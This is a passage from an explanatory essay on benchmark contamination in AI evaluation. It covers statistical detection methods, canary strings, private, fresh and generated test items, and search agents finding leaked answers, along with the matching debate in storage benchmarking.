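2. Shuffle the items and calculate the probability again. Repeat this m times.
3. Count the shuffled versions that are more probable than the published one, and call this number b.

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, p is 1/100. An uncontaminated model would produce a value this low only once in 100 tests. In effect, a random order is an incompressible string attached to the benchmark. For 1,000 items, it contains about 8,500 bits that knowledge of the subject doesn't help a model predict.

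Very small p-values would require an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues split the file into 50 blocks and shuffled the items within each. For every block, they subtracted the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version, then used a t-test to check whether the mean difference was above zero.

The test's sensitivity was measured on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets. Sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data gave p-values below one in ten billion. The three that appeared once gave p-values of 0.16 to 0.48, so the test missed them. Detection became reliable at around four copies. The test gave little evidence of contamination in public models such as Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions, was only borderline after correction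 for the number of tests.

The p-value is valid only if the published order is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues had to exclude 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged them for models that could not have trained on them. This makes the results in *MEGAVERSE* (2023) harder to interpret. It applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it examined except the base version of Gemma. One of those benchmarks, XQUAD, asks several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, even a model that never trained on it may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Gemma's negative result suggests that this grouping does not fully explain the positive results.

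Benchmark authors can prevent the problem by shuffling their items before publication and saying so. Even then, the test misses models trained on the items in another order or one at a time, as is common in later training stages.

### The shortest prompt that produces a text

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, measure compressibility more literally. They look for the shortest prompt, however meaningless, that makes the model output a given text exactly:

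adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt

Schwarzschild and colleagues divide the number of tokens in a text by the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it, and they count the text as memorised when this ratio is above 1. A 24-token quotation has a ratio of 6 if its shortest prompt has four tokens, while a random ten-token string that needs a 12-token prompt has a ratio of 0.83. The definition resembles Kolmogorov complexity, with the prompt as the program and the model as the programming language.

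The counting argument for random files applies here too. A model that always picks the most probable token gives one output per prompt, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at most about one in 50,000 strings of a given length can be produced by a prompt shorter than the string itself. The argument does not cover ordinary prose, which is more predictable. At 3 bits per token, a new 20-token sentence takes 60 bits to encode, and four freely chosen tokens can hold about 62 bits, so a short prompt might exist even for a sentence the model has never seen.

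Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore tested this. They never found a shorter prompt for sentences from news articles published after the models' training, or for any of 100 random strings. For Pythia-1.4B, they found shorter prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations.

The method can detect memorised text that a completion test misses. A system prompt that told Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotes stopped it from giving them when asked, but adding a couple of well-chosen tokens still made it produce a 16-word quotation. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to forget some answers. After 16 steps, it could no longer complete any of them exactly, but many still had a ratio above 1.

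The search starts with a few random tokens, changes them step by step, and drops one token after each success. It may miss the shortest prompt, so a low ratio does not rule out memorisation. A high ratio can also occur when the model follows a rule, as when a short request makes it count from 1 to 1,000. For benchmarks, the ratio is more useful for whole items than for answers, which are often too short to have a shorter prompt.

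### Planted random strings

Developers can measure memorisation more precisely by adding random strings, called canaries, to the training data. These play the same role as the random sequences that Morris and colleagues used to measure storage capacity. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. They then ranked all the sentences of this form by the probability the model gave them:

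exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

There are a billion nine-digit strings, so the maximum exposure is log₂ of a billion, or 29.9 bits. The planted number ranked first and therefore had this maximum exposure. At rank 1,000, its exposure would have been 19.9 bits. A string the model has not memorised typically ranks near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit.

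A completion test could easily have missed this canary. The complete planted number was more probable than any other, but the model's most probable first digit was 0, not the correct 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses the same formula, comparing the probability of the true code with that of alternatives, to detect slight memorisation that doesn't show up in the model's output.

Benchmark authors use a different kind of canary. The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, contain a unique hexadecimal string so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have reproduced the string. Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark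 data.

A model that reproduces the BIG-bench canary string must have been exposed to some text containing it, because it could not guess the string by chance, but that text need not have included any BIG-bench answers. Other benchmarks have copied the string, and it also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation. Google tries to remove text containing the benchmark questions rather than filtering on the string, which could leave such posts in its training data. A developer who removes every file with the string may still miss copies of the questions that lack it.

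### Accuracy on current models

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 11 open base models with known training data. The paper's own method needs only the model's output. The model predicts the next token at selected points in a document, first from the document alone and then with extracts from similar documents in the same dataset placed before it. The extracts tend to help with unseen text, but with memorised text they more often disrupt a correct prediction. An earlier method, CoDeC, uses the same idea but needs token probabilities.

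The table shows how well the methods distinguished whole datasets that a model had trained on from datasets it had not. The last column gives the share of training datasets that each method detected when it wrongly flagged 5% of the others.

| Method | Requires token probabilities | AUC | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Yes | 0.585 | 12% |
| Min-K% | Yes | 0.599 | 13% |
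| zlib ratio | Yes | 0.759 | 15% |
| CoDeC | Yes | 0.961 | 70% |
| Lau and colleagues | No | 0.952 | 89% |

At these rates, if 10 out of 100 benchmarks were contaminated, the zlib ratio would correctly flag one or two and wrongly flag four or five. The new method would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag just as many as the zlib ratio. Its real advantage may be smaller, because the unseen datasets were all newer than the training data and may have differed from it in other ways. A version of the completion test reached an AUC of only 0.73, since models rarely reproduce prose that appeared once in their training data.

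Reinforcement learning makes detection harder because it rewards correct answers however they are worded, whereas pretraining directly raises the probability of the training text. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on half the problems from two maths contests. Perplexity, Min-K% and similar methods barely distinguished these problems from the other half. Tao and colleagues did better by asking a model for a second, different solution. If the model's uncertainty varied from token to token in much the same way in both solutions, they took this as a sign that it had trained on the problem. This method also needs the token probabilities.

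Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, showed that reinforcement learning can also hide earlier contamination. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions to half the items in six benchmarks. Loss and Min-K% then detected the contamination with an AUC of about 0.73, and a method that compares the model with a reference model reached 0.89. Reinforcement learning on other problems lowered these AUCs considerably, but the contaminated model still scored 45.6% on average, against 40.5% for a model with clean training. Items that a model saw only during a short run of reinforcement learning did not clearly raise its score, so the blind spot that Tao and colleagues found is somewhat less worrying.

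When Wang and colleagues contaminated strong reasoning models in the last step of training, almost every detection method did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark, so the seen items no longer stood out. This resembles the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, in which training on equivalents of some items also raised scores on the rest.

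For commercial models, testers often have neither the training data nor the token probabilities. Lau and colleagues tried their method on five models through the companies' interfaces. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, so their results were unusable. For Kimi-K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the models had probably seen scored about the same as material from 2026. A more capable model also predicts more tokens correctly without the added extracts, so there are fewer points where the extracts can make a difference.

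Completion tests can still give positive evidence for such models. OpenAI, for example, got three of them to reproduce fixes from SWE-bench Verified. A negative result can't rule out contamination, so the disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose for benchmark scores allows "unknown" as an entry. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that auditors also report what access they had, what data they used to calibrate the method, its false positive rate, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff.

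## How can items be new to the model and still test the ability?

Testers often can't find out what a model has memorised, so many try to use items it cannot have seen. In a speed test, a random generator easily supplies new data. A benchmark item is harder to make, because the model must be able to reach the answer through the ability under test but not by recalling it. The table compares the main methods.

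| Method | Why the model should not have the answer | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | The authors never publish the items | Outsiders can't check the items | Testing a commercial model exposes the items, and developers can practise on similar public ones |
| Items dated after training | The answer did not exist when training ended | Authors must keep writing new items | Later models may have trained on them |
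| Altered versions of known items | The remembered answer no longer fits | Fairly low | The change can make the item harder or easier |
| Item generator | There are too many items to store | Low once someone has written the program | Developers can train models on the rule |
| New puzzle family | Nobody has trained on puzzles of that kind | High, if designers make every puzzle by hand | The novelty wears off |
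| Unsolved problems | Nobody knows the answer | Experts or proof-checking software must verify each solution | Most models may score zero, and each problem works only once |

### Private test sets

The simplest method is to keep the items secret, as Scale AI did with GSM1k, its counterpart to the school maths benchmark GSM8K. But to test a commercial model, a tester normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and the developer could keep them.

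ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's ARC benchmarks, has two secret sets of puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes 120 "semi-private" puzzles, which commercial models have already received and which might leak, and 120 fully private ones for the final scoring of a yearly competition. The competition systems run offline, so they can't transmit the puzzles.

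A secret test also becomes less reliable as people learn their scores on it. Suppose 100 versions of a system can each solve half of all puzzles of some kind. On a test of 120 puzzles, the standard error is 4.6 points, and the luckiest version will score about 61%. If the developers keep that version, they have fitted their system to the test without seeing the puzzles. It would score about 50% on a new set.

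ARC Prize limits this effect by using the semi-private set for the leaderboard during the competition and the private set for the final ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two 2026 competitions, so the precaution seems sensible. Larger tests are less affected. With 10,000 items, the luckiest of 100 versions would score only about 1.3 points too high, which may be one reason Recht and colleagues found so little sign of the problem after years of tuning on CIFAR-10.

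Keeping test items secret doesn't stop developers from training models on similar public items. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. But the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. Chollet and colleagues infer that Google's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They believe this helps models solve the secret puzzles, because the public ones are so similar, but they can't say how much it helps.

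The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the new score comes from the hidden part of the test. The winning system is therefore very unlikely to have memorised the puzzles, but we can't tell from this how much of the rise comes from better abstract reasoning and how much from practice with this type of puzzle. Practice can apparently raise scores a lot, as Faisal mentions that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

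### Items newer than the training data

A model cannot have memorised a fact that did not exist when its training ended. MathArena therefore uses newly set maths contests. LiveCodeBench uses programming contest problems and records when each one came out, and LiveBench regularly replaces its questions with new ones.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) extends the method to agents (models that can take actions before answering) that search the web. The usual test for such agents is BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online. Without any tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly within four attempts. An agent can therefore score well on BrowseComp by guessing answers from memory and using the web to confirm them.

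*LiveBrowseComp* also gave agents a working search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. All six models did worse than they had without search. MiniMax M2.5 fell to 8.0%, and the average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. The agents apparently gave up correct guesses when they couldn't confirm them. The result may overstate how much they depend on confirmation, because some of the remaining documents were deliberately misleading.

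To write questions that memory could not answer, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Collect recent events from six databases that cover news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes.
2. Discard events that older information would reveal, events that received wide coverage, and facts that might still change, such as box-office totals.
3. Have trained writers compose a question that takes several steps to answer and depends on at least one fact from the past 90 days.
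4. Have other people check that the answer is correct and unique, and that no older page could replace the recent one.
5. Give the question to three more people, and drop it if any of them solves it within 30 minutes.

This produced 335 questions. If each of the three solvers spent the full half hour on every question, the last step alone took about 500 hours, plus the time spent on rejected questions.

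Without search, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the ranking of the models changed. People needed about the same effort for both tests, so the new questions don't seem to be harder. Memory probably explains much of the gap, although search tools may also be worse at finding new and obscure pages than old ones.

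Such questions do not stay new for long. Models that finish training after the events may know the answers, and they could also have trained on *LiveBrowseComp*, which is available on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. A new edition solves this problem but may differ in difficulty, which makes it hard to compare a 2026 model with a 2027 one.

Forecasting questions ask about events that have not happened yet, so nobody can memorise or look up the answers. However, the tester has to wait for the outcomes, and luck affects the result. Suppose each event in a test has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows this and always says 70% has an average log loss of 0.88 bits per question, against 1 bit for someone who always says 50%. That difference reaches two standard errors after about 90 independent questions. A model with web access could also copy the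 odds from a betting market.

### Altered versions of known items

Changing an existing item takes less work than writing a new one. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They then produced 50 versions of each problem, which made 50 test sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models.

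Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range on the altered sets. The drop was larger for models such as Gemma2-9B and Phi-3, and negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the models had seen GSM8K in training, which fits the results for the Phi and Mistral models on GSM1k.

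The count of 21 out of 25 is weaker evidence than it looks because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have slightly easier numbers than their altered versions, nearly every model would have done better on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original range and checked that models could still do the arithmetic, so any difference in difficulty should be small.

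They also treated the spread in scores between sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. Chance alone could produce a spread this large. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be 16 points apart. The spread would be somewhat smaller if the model found some problems much easier than others.

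In a further experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to each problem that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. The model now also had to decide which information to ignore, so the drop is weak evidence of memorisation. They suspected that models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning, but later results in mathematics have made that view outdated.

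A counterfactual task changes a rule the model knows well, so the familiar answer becomes wrong. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 36 = 81. In base nine, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right, the answer is 82. A model can get this right by understanding place value, but not by recalling the ordinary sum. But most people would also be slower and less accurate in base nine, so a lower score could simply reflect a lack of practice.

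Disguising the SWE-bench projects may also have made the items harder. A tester can check by making the same change to items that no model has seen, as Chen and colleagues tried to do with newer tasks. If scores on those items also fall, the change has made them harder.

### How large must a generator's range be?

An item generator can produce more items than any author could write. Whether a model could have memorised them depends on how many different items the generator can produce.

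A three-digit and a four-digit number can be paired in 900 × 9,000 = 8.1 million ways, and each product takes about 23 bits to store. A table in a fixed order does not need to store the questions, so the whole table takes about 186 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it would fit into a network with about 52 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

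| Length of the two factors | Possible pairs | Bits per product | Parameters needed for the whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 digits | 8.1 million | about 23 | about 52 million |
| 5 and 5 digits | 8.1 billion | about 33 | about 74 billion |
| 10 and 10 digits | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ | about 66 | about 1.5 × 10²¹ |

A large language model could in principle store every product of two five-digit numbers, though it would have little room for anything else. Storing every product of two ten-digit numbers would take 1.5 billion times as many parameters as a trillion-parameter model has.

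However, a model can benefit from having seen only part of the table. If its training data contained a million different pairs from the smallest range, about 12% of new test items would already be in it. With ten-digit factors, even a trillion training examples would cover only about one test item in 81 million.

Some generators produce less variety than their range suggests. One that starts from a 32-bit seed can produce at most 4.3 billion different items, however long the numbers are. Anyone who reuses a published seed gets the same test. Problems from one template may all need the same solution, even with different numbers. The 5,000 problems in *GSM-Symbolic* come from 100 templates. If the correlation between versions of the same problem is 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 196 independent problems.

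New items can also contain familiar patterns that help a model guess the answer. For example, the product of two random whole numbers ends in 0 about 27% of the time, so a model that can't multiply can guess 0 as the last digit and be right far more often than one time in ten. The counting questions in VSI-Bench had a similar weakness. Testers should therefore run a blind baseline on generated items too.

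### Training on the rule

A larger range prevents a model from storing the answers, but not from learning the rule that produces them. Multiplication follows the same rule for three digits as for ten, and a program of a few lines that applies it would answer every item in the table correctly.

Developers can also run the generator themselves to get unlimited examples with correct answers, which are well suited to reinforcement learning. Reasoning Gym, a public library of more than 100 item generators, was intended for training models as well as testing them. Small networks can learn a rule of this kind. Song and Ye's tiny networks learned arithmetic with remainders but could do nothing else.

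Whether such training spoils a test depends on what the testers want to conclude. A model that has practised multiplication on millions of generated items can multiply, but testers would be wrong to treat its score as a measure of mathematical reasoning, because the model can now do well without that broader ability.

The evidence on how far such training carries over is mixed:

- **To new items of the same type.** The gain is usually large. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on equivalents of half of the MuSR puzzles, most of the gain carried over to the other half. The winner of the 2025 ARC competition, NVARC, relied heavily on artificially generated training data.
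- **To another test of the same skill.** It can be considerable. In the same study, practice on equivalents of MBPP's programming exercises also helped substantially with HumanEval.
- **To harder items in the same format.** It seems limited. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a specialised network with 7 million parameters, which scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

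The last comparison mixes transfer with difficulty, since even a system with perfect transfer would score lower on a harder test. The programming result avoids this problem because HumanEval stayed the same and only the training changed. To learn what a generator's scores mean, researchers could repeat that design by training one copy of a model on the generator's items and comparing it with a copy that lacks this training on a separate test of the broader ability.

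Testers can also hold back whole rules. With 100 generators, they could publish 80 and keep 20 for testing, so that developers could practise the format but not the rules used in the test. The number of different rules then matters more than the number of items, and someone has to invent each rule.

### New puzzle families

The ARC benchmarks take this approach to its limit by giving each puzzle its own rule. After developers had practised extensively on the coloured grids, ARC Prize also changed the format. ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out by trial and error how a game works and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge in harder levels. The games require no language or specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

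A team of game designers made hundreds of these games by hand, and the best AI systems scored 0.26% at launch (ARC Prize, 2026). Models had done far better on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had reached 31%, or 54% with software that let it check and refine its answers. Almost none of that skill seems at first to have carried over to the new format.

However, part of the low score came from how the test handled memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With these two settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

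ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported results for both arrangements. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its reasoning from earlier moves. The December figures in the table are from Faisal.

| System | Date reported | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March 2026 | 0.26% | not reported |
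| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

New items rule out recall as an explanation for a high score, but they can't show whether a low score comes from the model or the test set-up. Gemini 4 Argon's score changes by almost 48 points depending on the set-up. Similarly, the network switch used only one of its eight processors because the testers had numbered their ports badly.

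The high scores are impressive. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, so it did not win by trying everything. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a 100% score from July for an agent called Tycho, but that was on the public demonstration games, which its developers could study. One competitor told ARC Prize that results on the public games were a poor predictor of results on the competition leaderboard. A score on the semi-private games is therefore much stronger evidence, though it is unclear how much the companies had trained their models on similar games.

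New formats don't stay difficult for as long as they used to. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, and o3 scored about 76% on it in December 2024. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months after the benchmark launched. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Problems nobody had solved

A model can't have memorised the solution to an unsolved problem or find it on the web. Unsolved problems work best as test items in mathematics, because experts or proof-checking software can verify a proof without an answer key. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about loops in networks. Faisal mentions two further results, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

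These results show beyond reasonable doubt that models can do more than repeat what they have read. The results are much less useful for comparing models, because most models would fail all such problems and the test could not rank them. Each problem also works only once, because the published proof can enter the training data of every later model. When a person and a model work together, it can be hard to tell how much of the proof to credit to the model.

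Readers also can't work out a success rate from published successes alone. If a company tries 1,000 problems and announces the ten it solves, readers see ten successes from a system that succeeds 1% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the problems before the test and reporting every failure. Even then, nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is, or whether it has stayed open only because few people tried it.

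A model's performance on one kind of new item may be a poor guide to its performance on another. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a famous conjecture but initially did badly at simple puzzle games, at least under the official conditions.

### Answers found during the test

Many systems can now search the web while they answer. An item that was new when training ended may be online with its answer by the time of the test. The web then works like a cache on a network link, which stores earlier traffic. An item therefore has to be hard even for a system that can look things up in its training data and in everything it can reach during the test.

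Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, checked whether three search agents from the company Perplexity had found copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face. The agents had done so for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the test and adopted it.

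Han and colleagues measured the effect by blocking Hugging Face and repeating the affected questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. These questions made up only 3.4% of the test, so the leak added at most about half a point to the overall score. But answers may also have leaked from other sites. Scores also fell when the agents could only use pages from before the benchmark's release, so later pages had helped too. Some of that help may have been legitimate, and the date filter was imperfect because many pages have no date.

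Old benchmarks are the most exposed to contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found the correct answer in the results for 25.3% of them. A short answer can turn up in a search result by coincidence, so a stricter test also required much of the question's wording to appear. By that standard, 13.8% were contaminated.

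Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguished degrees of leakage on six sets of medical questions. An agent might see only a web address that points to a benchmark, find the question or its source text, or find the question with its answer. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba. On MedMCQA, a large set of exam questions, it found the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. On the other five sets, the share was between 1% and 8%.

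The agent scored 72.5% on MedMCQA without web search and 87.3% with it. It got 97.5% right in the largest group of questions with leaked answers, and 84.4% right on questions where it saw only a suspicious web address. If it would also have scored 84.4% on the leaked questions without the leak, finding the answers added about 3 points to its overall score. Most of the gain from searching would then have come from ordinary research, or from leaks that Wang and colleagues did not detect.

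They also say that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 HLE questions. That is probably too high. The figure matches the difference between the agent's score on the whole set (24.8%) and its score on the questions where no suspicious address came up (20.8%). But the agent found the answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. On MedQA, the agent scored higher on the questions without suspicious addresses than on the whole set, so the questions with suspicious addresses probably differ in other ways too.

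The risk also depends strongly on the agent, so a leakage rate measured on one agent is a poor guide to the rate for another. Tongyi Deep Research found answers to about 3% of the MedQA questions, but Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions. Han and colleagues found that the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents they tried in 2025 almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face.

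Blocking known copies of a benchmark helps, but new copies can appear on forums and exam-preparation sites. Wang and colleagues recommend running agents in an isolated environment and publishing their search queries and the pages they visited, so that others can look for leaks. Testers can run a reasoning test offline. To test search itself, *LiveBrowseComp* used a fixed library of documents in some of its experiments. The agent can search the library as it would the web, but the testers choose its pages.

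## When should memorised or predictable material stay in a test?

How a test's result will be used determines whether the test should exclude everything a system can compress or recall. *Reporting IP Network Performance Metrics* (Morton, Ramachandran and Maguluri, 2012) distinguishes two uses of network measurements. Network characterisation describes the network itself, for example to find faults or check a service agreement. Application performance estimation predicts how well an application, such as a video call, will run over the network as it is. For the second use, the paper recommends test traffic that resembles what the application sends.

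Fabini and Morton apply the distinction to links that transmit only at fixed intervals. Neither document applies it to compression, but it fits the SandForce dispute, where buyers needed one figure for the hardware and another for their own files.

### Storage tests with a set compression ratio

Makers of large storage systems use the second purpose to argue against random test data. Pure Storage sells arrays, sets of drives that work as one, which compress and deduplicate everything they store. A post on its blog calls it "methodologically unsound" to test such an array only with data it can't reduce, and compares this to testing a waste compactor with steel ball bearings. In the company's own test, an array handled 63% to 85% more operations per second when it could reduce the data about 5.2-fold. A customer with similar data who relied on the random-data figure would underestimate the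 array's speed.

Dell Technologies' *When Performance Testing Your Storage, Avoid Zeros!* (2024) recommends testing with random data at a minimum. The test program Diskspd fills its files with zeros by default, and an array that detects zeros can store them while using its disks very little. Dell warns that random data can also misrepresent a system that compresses, and considers the customer's real workload the best test.

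Some test programs let the tester choose how compressible the data are. fio, an open-source program, writes random data by default and has two main settings for changing this:

- **Compression percentage.** At 50%, fio by default alternates 256 random bytes with 256 bytes of a fixed pattern, such as zeros.
- **Duplication percentage.** At 50%, half of the blocks that fio writes are exact copies of other blocks.

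With both settings at 50%, a device that removed all the repetition would need to store only a quarter of the data.

Real devices may not reach the nominal ratio. Pure Storage used another program, vdbench, to generate data with fourfold duplication and fourfold compression. That should allow a 16-fold reduction, but the array achieved only a 5.2-fold reduction. Another company's array might achieve more or less with the same data. Pure Storage advises customers to load a sample of their data onto one of its arrays, measure the reduction, and use test data that reduces by the same amount for every array they are considering. The problem is that this matches the test data to the customer's data only for Pure Storage's compressor, so the two might reduce by different amounts on another company's array.

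Both companies sell systems that look better with compressible data, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. It is still sound for a buyer who knows how compressible their data are, but not for one who encrypts data before storing them, because the array then receives nearly random data.

### When recall is the ability under test

Some AI benchmarks are meant to measure recall. OpenAI's SimpleQA asks short factual questions, such as which university gave a particular scientist a bachelor's degree. The answers can't be worked out by reasoning, so removing every question whose answer appears in the training data would leave almost no test. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) designed *SimpleQA Verified* to measure how well a model recalls facts from its parameters, without a search tool, and they classed only 3.7% of its questions as requiring any reasoning.

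The original SimpleQA had 4,326 questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Removing questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another left 2,664 and lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly, from 55.1 to 54.4. The repetition had made the test narrower without noticeably raising this model's score.

Memorising the test questions is also a problem for a test of recall. Suppose a model knows half of all facts of a certain kind, and its developer trains it on the 1,000 questions and answers in the benchmark. The model then knows those 1,000 facts, but its score of 100% greatly overestimates the share of other such facts it knows. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes the same effect in schools. When teachers move lesson time to the topics that usually come up in a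 test, pupils do improve on those topics, but the total score no longer represents the whole subject.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes known facts in its recall test but keeps half of the 2,104 questions private. Every answer must appear in Wikipedia, so models have probably seen it in training.

### What users and risk assessors want to know

The questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* reflect what many people want to know, such as the boiling point of a particular chemical. Someone who asks this only needs the right number, and doesn't care whether the model remembered it or worked it out. Much real work is also repetitive. If a share f of a user's tasks are familiar to the model, then

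expected success rate = f × rate on familiar tasks + (1 − f) × rate on new tasks

If half of a user's tasks are familiar and half are new, a model that succeeds on 90% of the familiar ones and 60% of the new ones would succeed on 75% overall. A test with only new tasks would give a score of 60% and underestimate how useful the model is to this user. Choosing f, the share of familiar tasks in the test, is much like choosing a compression percentage in the storage benchmarking tool fio.

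Memorised material should also stay in tests of dangerous knowledge, although this is inferred from the purpose of such tests and is not a published result. Suppose a harmful project requires 100 pieces of information. A model remembers 60 of them and can work out 20 of the other 40. It can supply 80 of the 100, but a test that dropped the memorised ones would score it at 20 out of 40, or 50%. Memorised answer letters should still be excluded, because knowing that the answer to question 12 is B doesn't help anyone carry out the project.

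Such a test should also use several ways of checking what a model knows. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and asked it to fill in the rest. They then asked about the fact in different wordings and in both directions, for example which band first played at a certain club and where that band first played.

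The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer immediately. Letting them reason first recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. These facts were harmless, and the percentages may differ for dangerous ones, but a single direct question could miss much of what a model can supply.

### Predicting performance on new problems

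A score meant to predict how a model will do on new problems has to exclude recalled answers, because the model can't recall answers to problems it hasn't seen. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that progress on a contaminated benchmark can fail to reflect progress in the underlying skill. It predicts that easy items will leak most often, so most of the useful information would come from hard items that few people have copied.

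*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers should separate reasoning from weaker ways of getting the right answer. Many items in common benchmarks only require recalling a stored definition, such as what a logical fallacy is called. A model could recall the name and still miss the fallacy in an unfamiliar argument.

These researchers and the designers of recall tests want to predict different things, so they don't really disagree. A conflict arises when someone uses one score for both purposes, for example when a company uses scores on old exam questions to choose a model for original research.

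### Can recall and reasoning be separated?

Excluding recall from a test would make little sense if reasoning were only a kind of recall. A person who solves a quadratic equation usually remembers the formula. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) gave models a searchable store of methods taken from earlier solutions, and their results in maths, science and programming improved. Stored methods evidently help a system solve problems.

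Remembering a method seems to differ from remembering an answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents had influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple maths problems. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, but almost never for the maths problems. The documents that influenced the maths answers often showed how to do the calculation, and a document that influenced one problem tended to influence others of the same type.

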